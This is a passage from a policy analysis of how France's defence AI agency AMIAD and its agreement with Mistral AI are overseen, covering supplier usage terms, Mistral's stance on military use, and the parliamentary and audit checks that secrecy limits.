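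The deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether the ethics committee was enough, given how fast the technology was changing. Rondepierre said he was not sure it was for him to judge. In October 2026, Thierry asked AMIAD how the forces could use AI in operations and still guarantee respect for humanitarian law.

### What Mistral AI forbids

A supplier can also set limits on military use. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) took effect on 28 November 2025, 18 days before the agreement was notified. It prohibits content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what an army might want from a language model.

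But the policy does not apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral AI's open models. The company's *Additional Terms* (2025), which took effect on the same day, require customers to follow the policy when they use its own infrastructure. An officer who planned a mission with the public assistant could therefore break the policy, but would not break it by giving the same prompt to a model on a ministry server.

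Mistral AI has promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure, so the policy almost certainly does not restrict the ministry unless the contract refers to it. The clause was still there in May 2026, when ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quoted it in *Prohibited Illegal Activities*. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the June version changed only a product name and how the company handles reports of violations. ConductAtlas found no change of substance in September.

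Mistral AI (2026) has separate standard terms for customers who run its products themselves, in force since 25 March 2026. They mainly protect the company's revenue and its models:

- customers whose licence limits use, for example to a number of seats, must report their use every quarter;
- the company may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to premises and computers;
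- customers must report any suspected leak of a model's weights immediately.

These terms are newer than the agreement, and the ministry probably negotiated its own. The French forces seem unlikely to give a company auditor free access to a secret network. Such an audit would also be more likely to find unlicensed copies than unlawful use.

These terms still require compliance with the usage policy for only one product group, audio, which includes voice cloning. They also forbid using those products for deception or disinformation. If the ministry's contract contained the same clause, the clause could stop a cyber unit from imitating an enemy officer's voice but would not stop a planner from using a text model to choose a target.

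"Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Arthur Mensch said on 28 May 2026, stating the company's position, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). He argued that the defence ministry had far more legitimacy to decide than a supplier, whose responsibility was to choose its customers. AFP reported no limit from him on autonomous weapons or surveillance, and noted that small Mistral AI models could be part of drones and other weapons. In RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*, he also argued that Europe needed its own military AI because its opponents already had it.

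Mensch has a financial interest in this position, since defence provided 10 to 15% of the company's revenue. His argument about legitimacy is still a good one, because voters can remove a government but have no such power over a software company. However, choosing customers carefully gives the company little control over later use. Mensch told AFP that the company always deployed models where "we can unplug them", although only the ministry can do that on an isolated military network.

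Anthropic took the opposite position in the United States, where it tried to stop the government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. AMIAD largely avoids that risk by running models on French machines, but its supplier is also unlikely to object to how the forces use the models.

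### Who checks the agency

With Mistral AI leaving these decisions to the State, the remaining checks have to come from public bodies.

| Body | Where it stands | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's executive committee | Inside the ministry | Hears the director account for his work |
| Contrôle général des armées | Inside the ministry, under the minister | Inspects the ministry's services and may attend the executive committee |
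| Defence committees | Parliament | Question officials and publish reports |
| Budget rapporteurs | Parliament | Examine spending and ask for documents |
| Court of Auditors (*Cour des comptes*) | Independent of the government and parliament | Audits public accounts and management |

The Contrôle général can be independent of AMIAD because it does not take orders from the agency's director. It is less suited to checking the minister, because it and AMIAD both report to the minister.

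Almost all the political groups on the Assemblée nationale's defence committee had asked for the January 2025 hearing. It lasted two hours, and the deputies asked about ethics, money, staff, energy and foreign dependence. The tone was friendly, and Jacques ended by telling Rondepierre that he could count on parliament's support. The hearing took place before both the March 2025 protocol and the later framework agreement, so nobody could ask about the terms of either.

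Rondepierre told the deputies that if they asked about a particular system, he could show them concrete evidence of how AMIAD had applied its ethical approach. However, they can only ask about systems they know about, and the ministry has not published a list.

The budget rapporteurs also reported too early to examine the agreement. *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense* (Rauch, 2025) is the defence committee's opinion on one of the main defence programmes for 2026. The Assemblée registered it on 29 October 2025, almost seven weeks before the notification. The debate on the 2027 budget was therefore the first regular chance for rapporteurs to ask what the ministry had ordered. The spending is also hard to trace because AMIAD's own budget line is in a different programme from the one Rauch covered.

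In much of what parliament has published about AMIAD, members call for it to do more. Deputies proposed a bigger budget for it, and the senators who reported on drones thought Pendragon was too small. As a budget rapporteur, Anne Le Hénanff instead recommended making it clearer who runs the ministry's digital policy.

Parliament has also considered closer checks on suppliers. The Sénat's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), the version that senators passed on 9 June, would let the State place a government commissioner in a company with a defence or security contract. The commissioner could attend board meetings and demand technical and financial information. The measure could apply to Mistral AI if the agreement is legally a defence or security contract. But the commissioner would examine matters such as costs and the company's ability to deliver, not how AMIAD used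 the models.

The same bill contains a better model for checking AMIAD, a requirement that the minister report annually to the chairs of parliament's defence committees on munitions production, use and stocks. A similar report on AI could list the systems in service, their suppliers and whether each had passed a legal review. The chairs could receive the sensitive parts in confidence.

### What secrecy keeps from them

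At the public hearing, Rondepierre withheld details of AMIAD's work on cyber operations and online influence campaigns, but offered to tell the deputies more in another setting. A closed hearing would help, but members of the defence committees do not automatically have access to classified documents. France's budget law gives the finance committees' rapporteurs broad rights to information, except on secret defence matters.

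The Court of Auditors can go further, because auditors with the right clearance can examine secret files. It cannot publish their contents, so the public may see only part of its findings. The court can audit the CEA, ONERA and SHOM as well as the ministry, so it could trace orders under the agreement across all of them.

The ministry could disclose some of the missing information, such as the agreement's ceiling, the total spent and the number of users, without revealing targets, system weaknesses or training data to an enemy. With those figures, a budget rapporteur could at least ask whether the models were worth the money.
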